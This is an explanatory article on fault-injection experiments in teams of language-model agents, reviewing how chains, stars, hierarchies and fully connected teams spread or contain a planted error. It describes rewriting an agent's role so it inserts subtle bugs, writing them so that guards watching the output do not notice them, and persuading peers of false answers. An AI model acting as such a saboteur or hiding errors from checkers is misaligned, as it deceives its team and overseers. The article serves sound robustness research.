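# Faulty agents in AI teams: experiments on how team structure spreads or contains errors

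## How researchers plant an error in a team of AI agents and measure the damage

A team of AI agents, which research papers usually call a multi-agent system, is a group of programs that work on one task and exchange messages about it. Each agent runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a given text. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model, which interprets, reasons and selects actions, plus its memory, its tools and the loop that keeps it going from step to step. Developers use such teams for software engineering, web navigation and office work, partly because they expect several agents to make fewer mistakes than one.

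That expectation needs checking, because messages between agents can spread mistakes as well as correct them. Several research groups have tested it by making one agent faulty on purpose, without telling the other agents, and comparing the team's results with those it gets without the interference.

A team of three agents has to write a function that tells whether a year is a leap year. A planner writes the rule, a coder turns it into a program, and a tester runs the program on a few years and reports the results. If the planner leaves out the exception for century years (1900 was not a leap year, although it is divisible by four), the coder correctly implements a wrong rule. The tester tries 2023 and 2024, gets the right answer for both, and the team delivers a function that fails on 1900. If the coder had made the same mistake instead, the tester could have caught it by comparing the program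 with the planner's correct rule. The damage therefore depends on which agent makes the error and what the other agents can see.

### Who hears whom

Researchers draw a team as a graph. Each agent is a point, and an arrow from the planner to the coder means that the coder receives the planner's messages. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NetSafe*, write the same thing as a grid of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if agent *i* sends to agent *j*. The pattern of arrows is the team's topology. Four patterns recur in the experiments:

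| Topology | Who receives messages from whom | Arrows among five agents | Longest route for a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | each agent hears only the one before it | 4 | 4 steps |
| Star | the central agent (the hub) hears every worker, and each worker hears only the hub | 8 | 2 steps |
| Hierarchy | four agents hear the one above them and may also hear each other | 4, or 16 if the four also talk | 1 step per level |
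| Fully connected team | every agent hears every other | 20 | 1 step |

In a fully connected team, a false claim reaches everyone at once, but so does an objection to it. In a chain, messages spread more slowly, and an agent late in the chain sees only what its predecessor passed on. A diagram of the team isn't enough to predict whether the false claim or the objection will have more influence.

Papers use the names in the table differently, especially "hierarchy". *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a hierarchy as a strict tree, in which every agent below the top hears from exactly one other. In its example, agent A instructs B and C, who also talk to each other, so B hears from two agents and the definition is not met. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a hierarchy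 is a supervisor who hands the task to a worker and checks what comes back. Its "flat" team is a chain with one extra link, which sends the worker's evidence straight to the agent that decides, whereas "flat" in Huang and colleagues means fully connected. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a shared message pool that all agents can read. Anyone comparing scores for "hierarchical" or "flat" teams across papers should first check which agents send messages to which.

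The topology determines which agents can influence which others, while the decision rule sets how the team's final answer is chosen. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, treat the two separately. Agents draft answers and exchange messages along the arrows, if there are any. A separate step then combines the drafts using a majority vote, a coordinating model that reads them all, or a formula that picks the draft closest to their average. One of their teams has no arrows and still delivers a single answer. In the leap-year team, the tester speaks last and so in effect decides the answer. If a study changes the arrows and the decision rule together, nobody can tell from its scores which change mattered.

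### Three ways to plant an error

Mistakes that arise naturally in a team of agents are hard to study because they come at irregular times and seldom repeat in the same form, so two topologies rarely face the same one. Engineers of dependable computer systems had this problem long before language models, and they addressed it with fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault at a chosen place and observing what follows. According to Zhou and colleagues, early tools imitated hardware faults in a computer's processor and memory. Later tools dropped, delayed or garbled messages between the parts of a distributed program, and the practice is now also used on live systems under the name chaos engineering.

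An experimenter can make a language-model agent faulty by rewriting its role, the standing instructions that tell it what to do. For example, a coder's instructions might ask for programs that look right but contain a subtle mistake. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the faulty agent gives a wrong answer, argues for it and tries to persuade any neighbouring agent that disagrees. Huang and colleagues use a tool called AutoTransform, which has a language model rewrite the role. A rewritten agent resembles a saboteur or an incompetent colleague, and it can defend its error over many rounds. However, the experimenter has only loose control over how much error it introduces. Huang and colleagues found that their rewritten agents sometimes made no errors, and that those running on the older model GPT-3.5 tended to stop following the instruction to make errors as the conversation grew longer.

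Editing messages in transit gives tighter control than rewriting an agent. Software changes the coder's message before the tester reads it. AutoInject, the companion tool from Huang and colleagues, lets the experimenter set the share of messages to alter and the share of lines to corrupt in each. Zhou and colleagues, who also lose, delay and truncate messages, check afterwards whether each planned fault reached its receiver. They found that 318 of 16,200 did not, and left those runs out of their analysis of the effects. The coder itself still works normally, so when the tester reports a problem, it can check its work and write a corrected version, which a rewritten agent has no reason to do.

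Seeding puts a false statement where an agent will read it, without changing the agents' roles or messages. The leap-year planner might find a note in its context saying that every fourth year is a leap year, without exception. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed a plausible but outdated notice about the move of a data source in the instructions of the agent that starts the work. Seeding and role rewriting may thus change the same block of text, but seeding misinforms the agent, while role rewriting orders it to err. A seed is also a single recognisable claim, so researchers can follow it from message to message much more easily than a scatter of small bugs.

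### What the measures capture and miss

Most studies report the performance drop, which is the team's score with nothing planted (the clean baseline) minus its score with the planted error. In one test by Huang and colleagues, a team of an analyst, a coder and a tester solved 76.2% of programming problems with nothing planted and 43.3% after the coder's role was rewritten, a drop of 32.9 points. The measure is easy to understand and close to what a user cares about.

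The drop in score depends heavily on how good the team was to begin with. Suppose a fault cuts one team from 90 solved tasks in a hundred to 70, and another from 40 to 20. Both lose 20 points, but the weaker team has lost half the tasks it could solve. Zhou and colleagues correct for this with a measure they call clean-conditional loss. They run every task with and without the fault, then report the share of tasks solved in the clean run that the fault breaks. If the faulty runs solved no tasks that the clean runs had failed, the loss would be 22% for the stronger team and 50% for the weaker one.

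A planted error can also raise a team's score. Huang and colleagues describe a case in which an agent spotted the planted bug and asked for a rewrite, which also fixed an older, unplanted bug. An unchanged score may therefore hide harm from the planted error that was offset by such repairs.

To see the spread itself, researchers count the agents that adopt the falsehood. Xie and colleagues have the most careful definition. An agent has adopted a claim if its output implies the claim, or if its conclusion would collapse without the claim. An agent that mentions the claim in order to reject it does not count. With *s* for the probability that a given agent has adopted the claim by a given step, the coverage of a team of *n* agents is the average

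S(t) = (s₁(t) + s₂(t) + … + sₙ(t)) / n.

Coverage doesn't measure whether the team's answer is right. A team of five can have 20% coverage and answer wrongly because the one agent that adopted the claim speaks last, or have 80% coverage and answer correctly because a sound judge overrules the four that adopted it. Zhou and colleagues recorded many such mismatches, though their faults include lost and late messages as well as false ones. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 89.4% were accompanied by a recorded change in the team's later work and 80.2% ended in failure. The team succeeded despite such a change in 1,457 runs.

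Yu and colleagues use a measure that falls between the two kinds of measure. They record each agent's accuracy after every round of messages and average it over either all agents or only the normal ones. In a team of five with one agent that is always wrong, the average over all agents cannot exceed 80%, even if the other four answer perfectly.

Studies of remedies usually report the share of lost performance that a remedy recovers. Huang and colleagues let agents in the same programming team challenge each other's work and added an agent to inspect all messages. The score with the faulty coder rose from 43.3% to 75.0%, which recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 lost points, or 96.4%. This was the most favourable case, and the same calculation on their scores gives 93.2% for edited messages. The share also leaves out how a remedy affects a team with no planted error. Letting agents challenge each other,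 without the inspector, lowered that team's score from 76.2% to 74.6%.

### What simple arithmetic predicts

Before any experiment, probability theory gives a rough idea of what to expect. The following is arithmetic under independence, which means that one agent's mistake makes another agent's mistake neither more nor less likely. Five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and the majority decides. The team is right if at least three agents are:

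10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942.

So the vote is right 94.2% of the time. The Condorcet jury theorem, an old result on majority decisions, describes this effect. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the theorem assumes that voters are equally competent, better than chance and independent, and that they choose between two options. Under those conditions, a larger jury is always more accurate.

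If one of the five agents is always wrong, at least three of the remaining four must be right for the majority to be right. The probability of that is 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴, or 81.9%. The single faulty agent lowers the team's accuracy by 12.3 points, to roughly that of one agent working alone. If two agents are always wrong, all three others must be right, which has a probability of 51.2%.

In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described a classic computer science problem about unreliable members of a group, the Byzantine generals problem. Generals camped around a city must agree on one plan but can communicate only by messenger, and traitors among them may tell different generals different things. The researchers proved that, with ordinary messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreement only if they make up more than two thirds of the total, so four generals can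 tolerate one traitor but three cannot. The proof assumes that loyal generals follow the procedure without mistakes. Language-model agents make mistakes and may believe the traitor, so the two-thirds rule does not guarantee agreement among them.

In a chain, the position of the fault matters more than the number of faults. Suppose the first of four agents makes an error and each of the three after it independently has a 50% chance of catching it. The error survives in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of runs. If the third agent makes the error, only one agent can catch it, and it survives in 50% of runs. If the last agent makes it, it always survives. The average across the four positions is 46.9%, nearly four times the rate for the first position, so the result of a study that always plants its error in the same place depends on that position as much as on the chain.

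### Why agents built on one model are not independent

Huang and colleagues note that most current teams run every agent on the same language model. Such agents share training data and habits, and they tend to fail on the same questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how far this goes with copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. On hard multiple-choice questions the copies' agreement stood at about 0.97 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, before they had exchanged a single message. To translate agreement into numbers of agents, the two researchers use a formula from survey statistics,

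N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of agents, ρ their agreement and N_eff the number of independent agents that would be worth as much. With ρ at 0.97, five agents count for 1.02 and thirty for 1.03. Messages can push agreement up further. On arithmetic problems with free-form answers it began at 0.51 and reached 0.78 after the agents had read each other's answers.

Mixing models helps, but their errors still overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap most among models that share a developer or architecture, and also among the more accurate models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. By the same formula, the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, against about 94% for independent judges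 with the same error rates. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. The reference answers were majority opinions of a hundred people on sentences that people themselves dispute, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Models also share errors on questions with firmer answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models fail, they pick the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the fifteen had the right answer.

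Suppose five voters are perfect copies that always give the same answer, and that answer is right 80% of the time. Their vote is then also right 80% of the time, compared with 94.2% for five independent voters. If one copy is replaced with an agent that is always wrong, the other four still outvote it, so the score stays at 80% and the performance drop is zero. The copies look far more resilient than the independent team, which drops 12.3 points, but only because voting had not improved their score to begin with. Their drop stays at zero only as long as the four copies vote without first reading the faulty agent's answer.

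## Six existing agent frameworks with one faulty member

In most working teams, colleagues check the faulty member's output before the team settles on an answer. For example, a tester runs the coder's program, or a judge hears both sides of a debate. Huang and colleagues took six such teams, all frameworks that other researchers had released for ordinary tasks, and made one member of each faulty. They first posted the study in August 2024 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Hierarchical teams lost the least performance, and the paper recommends them to developers. However, the study tested only two frameworks for each structure, and those frameworks differ in many ways besides who reports to whom.

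### How the faults get in

AutoTransform, the tool that rewrites an agent's role, is a prompt for a language model. The model identifies the agent's task from its role description, lists errors that other agents are unlikely to notice, and writes a new description that includes them. The prompt also warns that guards watch the agent's output but never read its instructions, which pushes the model towards subtler errors.

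AutoInject has two settings. P_m is the share of the faulty agent's messages that it alters, and P_e is the share of lines or sentences that it alters in each of those messages. For each chosen line, a language model receives the task, the kind of error wanted and the line itself, and returns a wrong replacement. The replacement introduces a bug into a program, changes a calculation in a math solution, or reverses the judgement in a comparison of two texts.

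If the messages are about equally long, the overall share of corrupted lines is P_m × P_e. Suppose a coder sends five messages of twenty lines each. With the default settings, P_m = 1.0 and P_e = 0.2, AutoInject corrupts four lines in every message, or twenty in all. With P_m = 0.2 and P_e = 1.0, it would also corrupt about twenty lines, but all in one message. A tester would probably notice the second pattern much more easily.

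GPT-3.5 did the rewriting and editing throughout. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, two OpenAI models that are now several generations old. Huang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. In the main experiments, each team had one faulty agent.

### The six teams and their tasks

| Framework | Structure | Agents | Faulty member | Agent listed as giving the final answer | Tasks |
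|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | chain | 5 | code engineer | test engineer | all four |
| Self-collaboration | chain | 3 | coder | tester | code only |
| Camel | fully connected | 2 | Assistant | User | all four |
| SPP | fully connected | 2 to 5 | programmer | AI assistant | code only |
| MAD | hierarchy | 3 | debater | judge | all four |
| AgentVerse | hierarchy | 4 | solver | critic | all four |

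MetaGPT imitates a software company, with roles such as product manager and engineer that pass work along by fixed procedures. Self-collaboration is a team of analyst, coder and tester; its scores with a rewritten coder appeared earlier. In Camel, an agent called the User gives instructions and an agent called the Assistant carries them out. SPP (Solo Performance Prompting) uses one model to play all the characters. In MAD (Multi-Agent Debate), two agents argue and a judge decides. AgentVerse recruits experts to suit the task and has a critic check the solution.

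The four tasks come from existing tests, each scored from 0 to 100. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and a program either passes or fails. CIAR has 50 arithmetic questions designed so that the obvious answer is wrong. For translation, Huang and colleagues took 100 Chinese sentences with ambiguous words from CommonMT and scored the English versions with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. FairEval has 80 pairs of answers written by two chatbots, and the team has to match human readers' judgment of which answer is better or whether the two tie.

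The tests are so small that one question changes the CIAR score by 2 points and the FairEval score by 1.25. A difference of a few points between frameworks on a single task therefore reflects only a few questions.

### Drops by structure and by task

Huang and colleagues report an average drop of 5.5 for hierarchies, 10.5 for fully connected teams and 23.7 for chains. They print these with percent signs, but the figures appear to be points on the 0-to-100 scale. The order was the same with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and whether the errors came from rewritten roles or edited messages.

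They attribute the order to what the top agent can see. In a hierarchy, a higher-level agent such as MAD's judge receives several answers to the same sub-task, so a good answer can survive alongside the faulty one. A fully connected team has plenty of discussion, but no agent has the job of choosing the best result. They say a chain also has no such leader, and its members cannot send messages back to the agent before them.

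The task made as much difference as the structure. Teams lost 22.6 points on average in code, 9.9 in math, 5.4 in text evaluation and 4.7 in translation. Huang and colleagues attribute the pattern to rigour: one wrong line can make a whole program fail, while a translation with one poor phrase keeps most of its score. They add that agents often overlook others' errors in translation and text evaluation because these tasks have no firm standard for what counts as wrong. The small drop in translation is thus weak evidence that the team caught anything, since the planted error may well have reached the final text and lowered the score only slightly.

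Code and math are also the tasks on which teams most outperform a single agent. Huang and colleagues found that one faulty member could reduce a team's performance on them to that of a single agent, or lower.

With GPT-3.5, editing messages did more damage overall than rewriting agents' roles, partly because the rewritten agents did not always make errors. With GPT-4o, rewriting roles did more damage because the stronger model more reliably followed the instruction to make hidden errors. Moving to GPT-4o improved both the faulty agent and the agents that might have caught its errors, so these averages may overstate or understate the damage with today's much stronger models.

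### How much error, and of what kind

For code, Huang and colleagues varied the amount and kind of error, using edited messages and GPT-3.5 only. The table shows scores when every message was altered. Semantic errors let the program run but give wrong results, such as a loop that starts at 1 when it should start at 0. Syntactic errors, such as a missing bracket or colon, stop the program from running.

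| Framework | Structure | Clean baseline | Semantic errors, 20% of lines | Syntactic errors, 20% of lines | Semantic errors, 60% of lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | chain | 50.0 | 26.8 | 29.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-collaboration | chain | 76.2 | 40.9 | 75.6 | 18.3 |
| Camel | fully connected | 62.2 | 29.3 | 42.7 | 10.4 |
| SPP | fully connected | 65.2 | 34.8 | 28.7 | 15.9 |
| MAD | hierarchy | 62.2 | 53.7 | 67.1 | 47.4 |
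| AgentVerse | hierarchy | 72.6 | 49.4 | 43.3 | 37.8 |
| Average | | 64.7 | 39.1 | 47.8 | 22.7 |

When every message was faulty, raising the share of faulty lines from 20% to 60% lowered the average score from 39.1 to 22.7. When only one message in five was faulty, going from 40% to 60% of the lines made little further difference, and MetaGPT, Self-collaboration and MAD even scored higher. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that a message with that many errors looks wrong, so other agents ask for a correction.

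In a third series, Huang and colleagues kept P_e at 0.2 and raised P_m, the share of altered messages. Scores fell steadily, but by less than when they raised P_e with every message altered. They conclude from the three series that the number of faulty messages matters more than the number of errors in each. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that adding errors to a message lowers scores only a little when most of the faulty agent's messages are clean, but a great deal when none are. A team that receives mostly clean messages can compare the bad one with the others, and will probably get an unaltered correction if it asks for one.

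Semantic errors did more harm than syntactic ones, with scores averaging 39.1 and 47.8 respectively. Huang and colleagues suggest that because language models are trained on vast amounts of working code, a missing bracket stands out, whereas a wrong loop bound looks like normal code and can be spotted only by understanding the task. That is plausible, but a single framework produces most of the gap. Self-collaboration runs its programs through a compiler, which rejects code with broken syntax, and it lost only 0.6 points to syntactic errors but 35.3 to semantic ones. Excluding Self-collaboration, the gap between the two kinds of error shrinks from 8.6 points to 3.4. In SPP and AgentVerse, syntactic errors did more damage than semantic ones.

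The same table complicates the ranking of structures. Averaging the two frameworks of each structure, semantic errors in a fifth of the lines cost chains about 29 points, fully connected teams about 32 and hierarchies about 16. Hierarchies still come out best, but fully connected teams do no better than chains. Syntactic errors cost chains about 11 points, hierarchies 12 and fully connected teams 28, and the chains owe their lead to the compiler. The hierarchies themselves differ widely. AgentVerse lost 23.2 points to semantic errors, exactly as many as the chain MetaGPT, while MAD lost 8.5. (As a share of the clean baseline, AgentVerse still did better, losing about a third where MetaGPT lost almost half.)

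With three fifths of the lines corrupted, the two hierarchies lost the least. AgentVerse lost 48% of its clean baseline and MAD lost 24%, while each of the other four frameworks lost at least 75%. This is the study's best evidence that the result is not about MAD alone.

### Planted errors that raised the score

Some teams did better with a planted error than without one. Four frameworks ran all four tasks and two ran only code, each with two models, for a total of 36 combinations. Huang and colleagues list ten gains with edited messages and one with rewritten roles. Of the ten, five came from MAD, three from Camel, two from AgentVerse and none from the chains. The largest gain was 12.1%, from MAD on text evaluation with GPT-3.5. The largest with GPT-4o was 4.2%, from MAD on code.

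Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is double checking, in which the rewrite that removes a planted bug also removes an older one. They write in their conference slides that additional errors make the existing ones more visible. An example is the Camel program mentioned earlier for the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on), which already returned 0 where it should have returned 1. AutoInject corrupted the lines just below, and the other agent complained only about the new bug.

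The other explanation is that errors prompt divergent thinking. Debaters that run on the same model tend to repeat each other, and a large error from outside can break the repetition. This fits with measurements of copied agents, which suggest that a second copy adds little. On this view, editing messages helps more than rewriting roles because the error comes from outside the agent, whereas an agent with a rewritten role makes up its own.

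The evidence for double checking is one worked example, and other results from the same study count somewhat against it as a general effect. Camel's clean baseline in code stayed at 62.2 when its agents were also told to challenge each other's work, so the instruction did not have the effect that a visible bug had in the example. Camel also talked longer over the harder problems and still got them wrong. In clean runs, it averaged 9.31 rounds for programs that passed and 9.79 for programs that failed. With planted errors, the averages were 8.89 and 11.57.

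Chance could account for part of the gains. Eight of the ten are in translation and text evaluation, where both the tests and the drops were small. A gain of 12.1% on FairEval amounts to at most ten of its 80 comparisons. Divergent thinking would be a more convincing explanation if a harmless disturbance, such as a correct but unusual answer, helped the debaters as much as a wrong one, but Huang and colleagues did not make that comparison in these experiments.

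Seven of the ten gains belong to the two hierarchies, and each one lowers the average drop for hierarchies. That average, 5.5, is therefore low partly because some teams improved when something disturbed them, which is different from a judge rejecting a bad answer.

### A fault in the agent that gives the orders

In the results so far, the faulty member did the work itself, as a coder, solver or debater. Huang and colleagues also rewrote the roles of two agents that assign work, to make them faulty. On the code task, Camel scored 25.3 with a faulty User and 29.3 with a faulty Assistant, while MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder. They conclude that agents that control broader aspects of a task matter more, since an Assistant whose role is to follow instructions has trouble recognising bad ones.

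Contrary to the simple arithmetic of chains, MetaGPT scored lower with a faulty product manager, even though that agent comes first and the later agents have every chance to catch its error. The later agents probably read the product manager's message as the definition of the task and have no separate idea of what the program should do. The leap-year coder was in the same position.

However, the differences are small, at 8 of 164 problems in MetaGPT and about 7 in Camel. The comparison is also in doubt, because the scores of 29.3 and 26.8 for the faulty Assistant and coder are identical to those in the table above, where AutoInject edited the messages. If Huang and colleagues took them from there, they compared a rewritten manager with a worker whose messages were edited, and the method could explain the gap as easily as the position.

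### Whether the hierarchy deserves the credit

None of the experiments put a faulty agent at the top of a hierarchy. In MAD the faulty agent was a debater, and in AgentVerse it was a solver. The judge in MAD and the critic in AgentVerse, which are listed as giving the final answer, always worked normally. The main result, an average drop of 5.5, therefore describes only hierarchies whose top agent works normally, which matters if faults near the top do more harm. A team with a faulty judge could do much worse, since no agent comes after the judge to overrule it.

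Camel is an odd example of a fully connected team because it has only two agents. A pair that exchanges messages is also a star with one worker, so it can hardly represent a group in which five agents hear each other. The two agents are also unequal, since Camel's prompts tell the User always to instruct and the Assistant never to. Huang and colleagues treat the User as a higher-level agent in the test of who gives the orders, but they count Camel as a team without a leader everywhere else. According to the prompts, the Assistant, which was the faulty member, prints the final answer once the User declares the task done.

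SPP is hardly a team, because one model writes every character's lines. An instruction that turns the programmer into a saboteur therefore probably can't be hidden from the other characters.

The frameworks differ in prompts and tools as well as structure. Self-collaboration, for example, has a compiler. In math, translation and text evaluation, Camel's User agent has "checker" in its title and is explicitly told to have wrong answers corrected. It has neither in code, where teams lost the most. MetaGPT counts as a one-way chain, but the prompt that Huang and colleagues wrote for its engineer has room for earlier results and an evaluation of them, which suggests that reviewed work could return to the engineer for another attempt.

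The averages also cover different mixes of tasks. Self-collaboration and SPP ran only code, so in the other three tasks "chain" means MetaGPT alone and "fully connected" means Camel alone. How much this matters depends on the order of averaging. If Huang and colleagues pooled all the combinations of framework and task, code would make up two fifths of the results for chains and for fully connected teams but only a quarter of those for hierarchies. A structure with the average drop on every task would then show a drop of 13.0 points with the mix for chains and fully connected teams, and 10.7 with the mix for hierarchies. This 2.3-point difference is far too small to explain the gap between chains and hierarchies, but it is nearly half of the 5-point gap between hierarchies and fully connected teams.

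Those 5 points have also changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier abstract, Huang and colleagues gave drops of 9.2% for hierarchies, 26.0% for fully connected teams and 31.2% for chains. The abstract in the proceedings now gives 5.5 for hierarchies, but the conclusion still cites 12.1% and 9.2% under the two methods, which are shares of the clean baseline in the GPT-3.5 runs. The order of the three structures never changed, but fully connected teams were almost as fragile as chains in the earlier figures and are much closer to hierarchies in the published ones. A developer deciding whether a fully connected team is a reasonable choice would draw opposite conclusions from the two abstracts.

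Huang and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They ran each framework with its own code and role design, and they write that this makes the effect of structure hard to separate from that of prompt wording. They used two frameworks per structure to average out the differences, but two is very few for that purpose. Their list of limitations also contradicts their explanation for the ranking. In the limitations, they write that chains and hierarchies have a leader and fully connected teams do not, but in the results they attribute the poor performance of chains partly to the lack of a leader.

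The remaining idea, that the judge sees several answers to the same sub-task, is a good one. In MAD, the planted error spoils one debater's program but not the other's. As a rough calculation, if the sound debater alone would solve as many problems as the clean team (62.2%), the faulty debater's program always fails, and nobody repairs it, then the team's score of 53.7% means that the judge chose the sound program in about 86% of the debates where it was correct. Self-collaboration has only the coder's program, so a tester who suspects a bug has to work out what is wrong with it, which is harder than choosing the better of two programs.

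But this argument supports having two agents do the same work, which a hierarchy need not do. AgentVerse's prompt for math problems, for example, shows the critic a single solution and asks for advice on how to correct it, so the critic acts much like a tester in a chain. If the critic in code also saw only one solution, the explanation would predict that AgentVerse loses more than MAD, and it did lose nearly three times as many points to semantic errors. The explanation would also predict that a chain with two independent coders holds up fairly well and that a manager over a single coder does not. AgentVerse and MAD differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the matter. A proper test would keep the agents, their instructions and the decision rule the same and change only who communicates with whom.

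## The same agents wired into different networks

Yu and colleagues' NetSafe framework (posted in October 2024 and published in Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2025) comes close to such a test. Six copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answer the same questions under the same instructions in five different networks, and one copy is faulty. On factual and commonsense questions, the chain held up best and the star did worst, although Huang and colleagues had found chains the most fragile. Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected networks are more exposed to false claims, but their results support the ranking better than they support that explanation.

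### How the agents exchange answers

Yu and colleagues call their message procedure RelCom, short for Relation Communication. In the first turn, each agent answers the question alone and writes its reasoning, answer and a memory of under 100 words. In every later turn, each agent receives its neighbours' latest answers and reasoning, but not their memories. It reads these alongside its own last answer and memory, then writes a new version of all three parts. All agents update together, and the process stops after the tenth turn. A false answer moves one step per turn, so it takes five exchanges to travel from one end of a six-agent chain to the other.

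The instructions tell normal agents to change their answer if they find another agent's reasoning valid and to keep it otherwise. The faulty agent's rewritten role tells it to argue for a wrong answer, which it receives with each question and must present as its own view. Yu and colleagues thus choose the faulty agent's error, whereas AutoTransform leaves that choice to the model.

In one published example, a fully connected team with two faulty agents had to judge whether the first law of thermodynamics states that energy cannot be created or destroyed. A faulty agent answered "false", arguing that the statement leaves out that energy can change form. A normal agent first answered "true" but changed its answer in the fourth turn. By the tenth, it was defending "false" as "the reference answer", a phrase from the faulty agent's instructions that had leaked into the messages.

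The questions came from three sets: 153 factual statements to mark true or false, 127 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, and 113 school-level arithmetic word problems from GSM8k. The score is the average accuracy of the five normal agents over three runs. The prompt that generated the factual statements asked only for correct ones, so the right answer was apparently always "true" and the faulty agent always had to argue against it.

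The faulty agent didn't stay wrong throughout. In the first version of their paper, Yu and colleagues report that its accuracy on facts in the chain, cycle and star rose by an average of 36 points in the second turn, then settled near 50%. They interpret this as random guessing, but an agent told to defend "false" could also switch to "true" on half the statements because its neighbours persuaded it. Either way, the normal agents faced a weaker opponent than one that is always wrong.

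### Accuracy by network and by turn

With one faulty agent, accuracy on the factual statements fell in all five networks, at very different speeds:

| Network | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 4 | Turn 6 | Turn 8 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5 | 91.2 | 88.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 84.2 |
| Cycle (a chain with its ends joined) | 93.9 | 89.4 | 84.8 | 82.1 | 80.7 | 78.2 |
| Binary tree | 93.9 | 90.1 | 83.8 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 75.0 |
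| Star | 95.0 | 88.8 | 80.3 | 72.9 | 68.6 | 66.8 |
| Fully connected | 94.1 | 89.7 | 85.8 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 80.4 |

The 29.7% drop in the paper's abstract is the star's relative fall from 95.03 before the agents exchange messages to 66.80 at the tenth turn, within one set of runs. The same star with nothing planted ended at 92.92, and measured against that, the drop is 26.1 points, or 28.1%. The published version also states that the star's accuracy dropped "by 26.0% and 22.1%" on facts and common sense, but these figures are the chain's lead over the star as a share of the star's score. The first version correctly used "differing" rather than "dropped".

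The next table gives accuracy after ten turns on all three tasks. Each cell lists the scores with zero, one and two faulty agents.

| Network | Facts | Common sense | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.7 / 84.2 / 81.4 | 65.8 / 65.4 / 63.6 | 87.6 / 83.7 / 82.7 |
| Cycle | 91.8 / 78.2 / 71.7 | 64.3 / 61.4 / 55.3 | 88.8 / 83.9 / 79.7 |
| Binary tree | 92.6 / 75.0 / 63.4 | 62.9 / 57.5 / 42.1 | 87.6 / 83.0 / 68.1 |
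| Star | 92.9 / 66.8 / 57.0 | 66.7 / 53.5 / 39.0 | 89.4 / 84.8 / 73.2 |
| Fully connected | 93.5 / 80.4 / 58.5 | 63.8 / 58.3 / 40.9 | 89.4 / 85.8 / 73.5 |

Yu and colleagues argue that the networks settle into a steady state, which would make the tenth turn a fair point of comparison, but only some of them had settled by then. The star was still losing 1.1 points per turn on commonsense questions at the end, and the tree with two faulty agents lost 2.4 points on arithmetic in the last turn. Both would probably have lost more in a longer conversation.

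### Whether connections explain the damage

With one faulty agent, the fully connected team beat the star on every task, and on facts it beat every network except the chain. This team has the most links, so false claims don't simply do more harm where there are more links.

What Yu and colleagues call a star is also denser than an ordinary star. They publish several static measures, which they calculate from the graph without running any agents. One is network efficiency,

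E = (1 / n(n − 1)) × Σ 1/d_ij,

where *n* is the number of agents, d_ij is the number of steps from agent *i* to agent *j*, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. In an ordinary star of six, five pairs are one step apart and the other ten are two steps apart, which gives an efficiency of 0.667. Yu and colleagues report 0.833, the value for a hub whose five workers also form a ring. Their other static measures fit this shape too, with the faulty agent at the hub. The same arithmetic shows that messages in their chain run both ways.

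Another possible explanation is the share of what each normal agent reads that comes from a faulty agent. In the star, each normal agent reads messages from the faulty hub and two normal neighbours, so the share is a third. In the fully connected team, each reads messages from the faulty agent and four normal ones, so the share is a fifth. In the chain, the faulty agent sits at one end and only one agent reads its messages directly. Adding a second faulty agent raised the share in the fully connected team to two fifths, and the team's accuracy on facts fell from 80.4 to 58.5. The chain lost only another 2.8 points.

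Eigenvector centrality, another static measure, gives a similar result. It rates an agent highly if its neighbours are themselves well connected. On facts and common sense, the normal agents were always less accurate in networks where the faulty agent was more central. Yu and colleagues compared the ordering of networks by centrality with their ordering by accuracy, using Kendall's tau, which runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for opposite ones. They got −0.90 on both tasks. This is close to a perfect prediction, because a measure of danger should run opposite to accuracy, but they took the minus sign to mean that centrality fails to predict safety.

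They prefer their own measure, attack path vulnerability, which is the share of shortest routes that use a link leading out of the faulty agent. They report a tau of +0.70 for it on facts, but recalculating from their published values gives −0.70, so they seem to have reversed the sign only for their own measure. If all measures are given the same sign convention, centrality does better on facts and common sense, and neither is much use on arithmetic. Their conclusion that the safety of a network can only be found by experiment therefore rests partly on this apparent error, though five networks are too few to prove the opposite.

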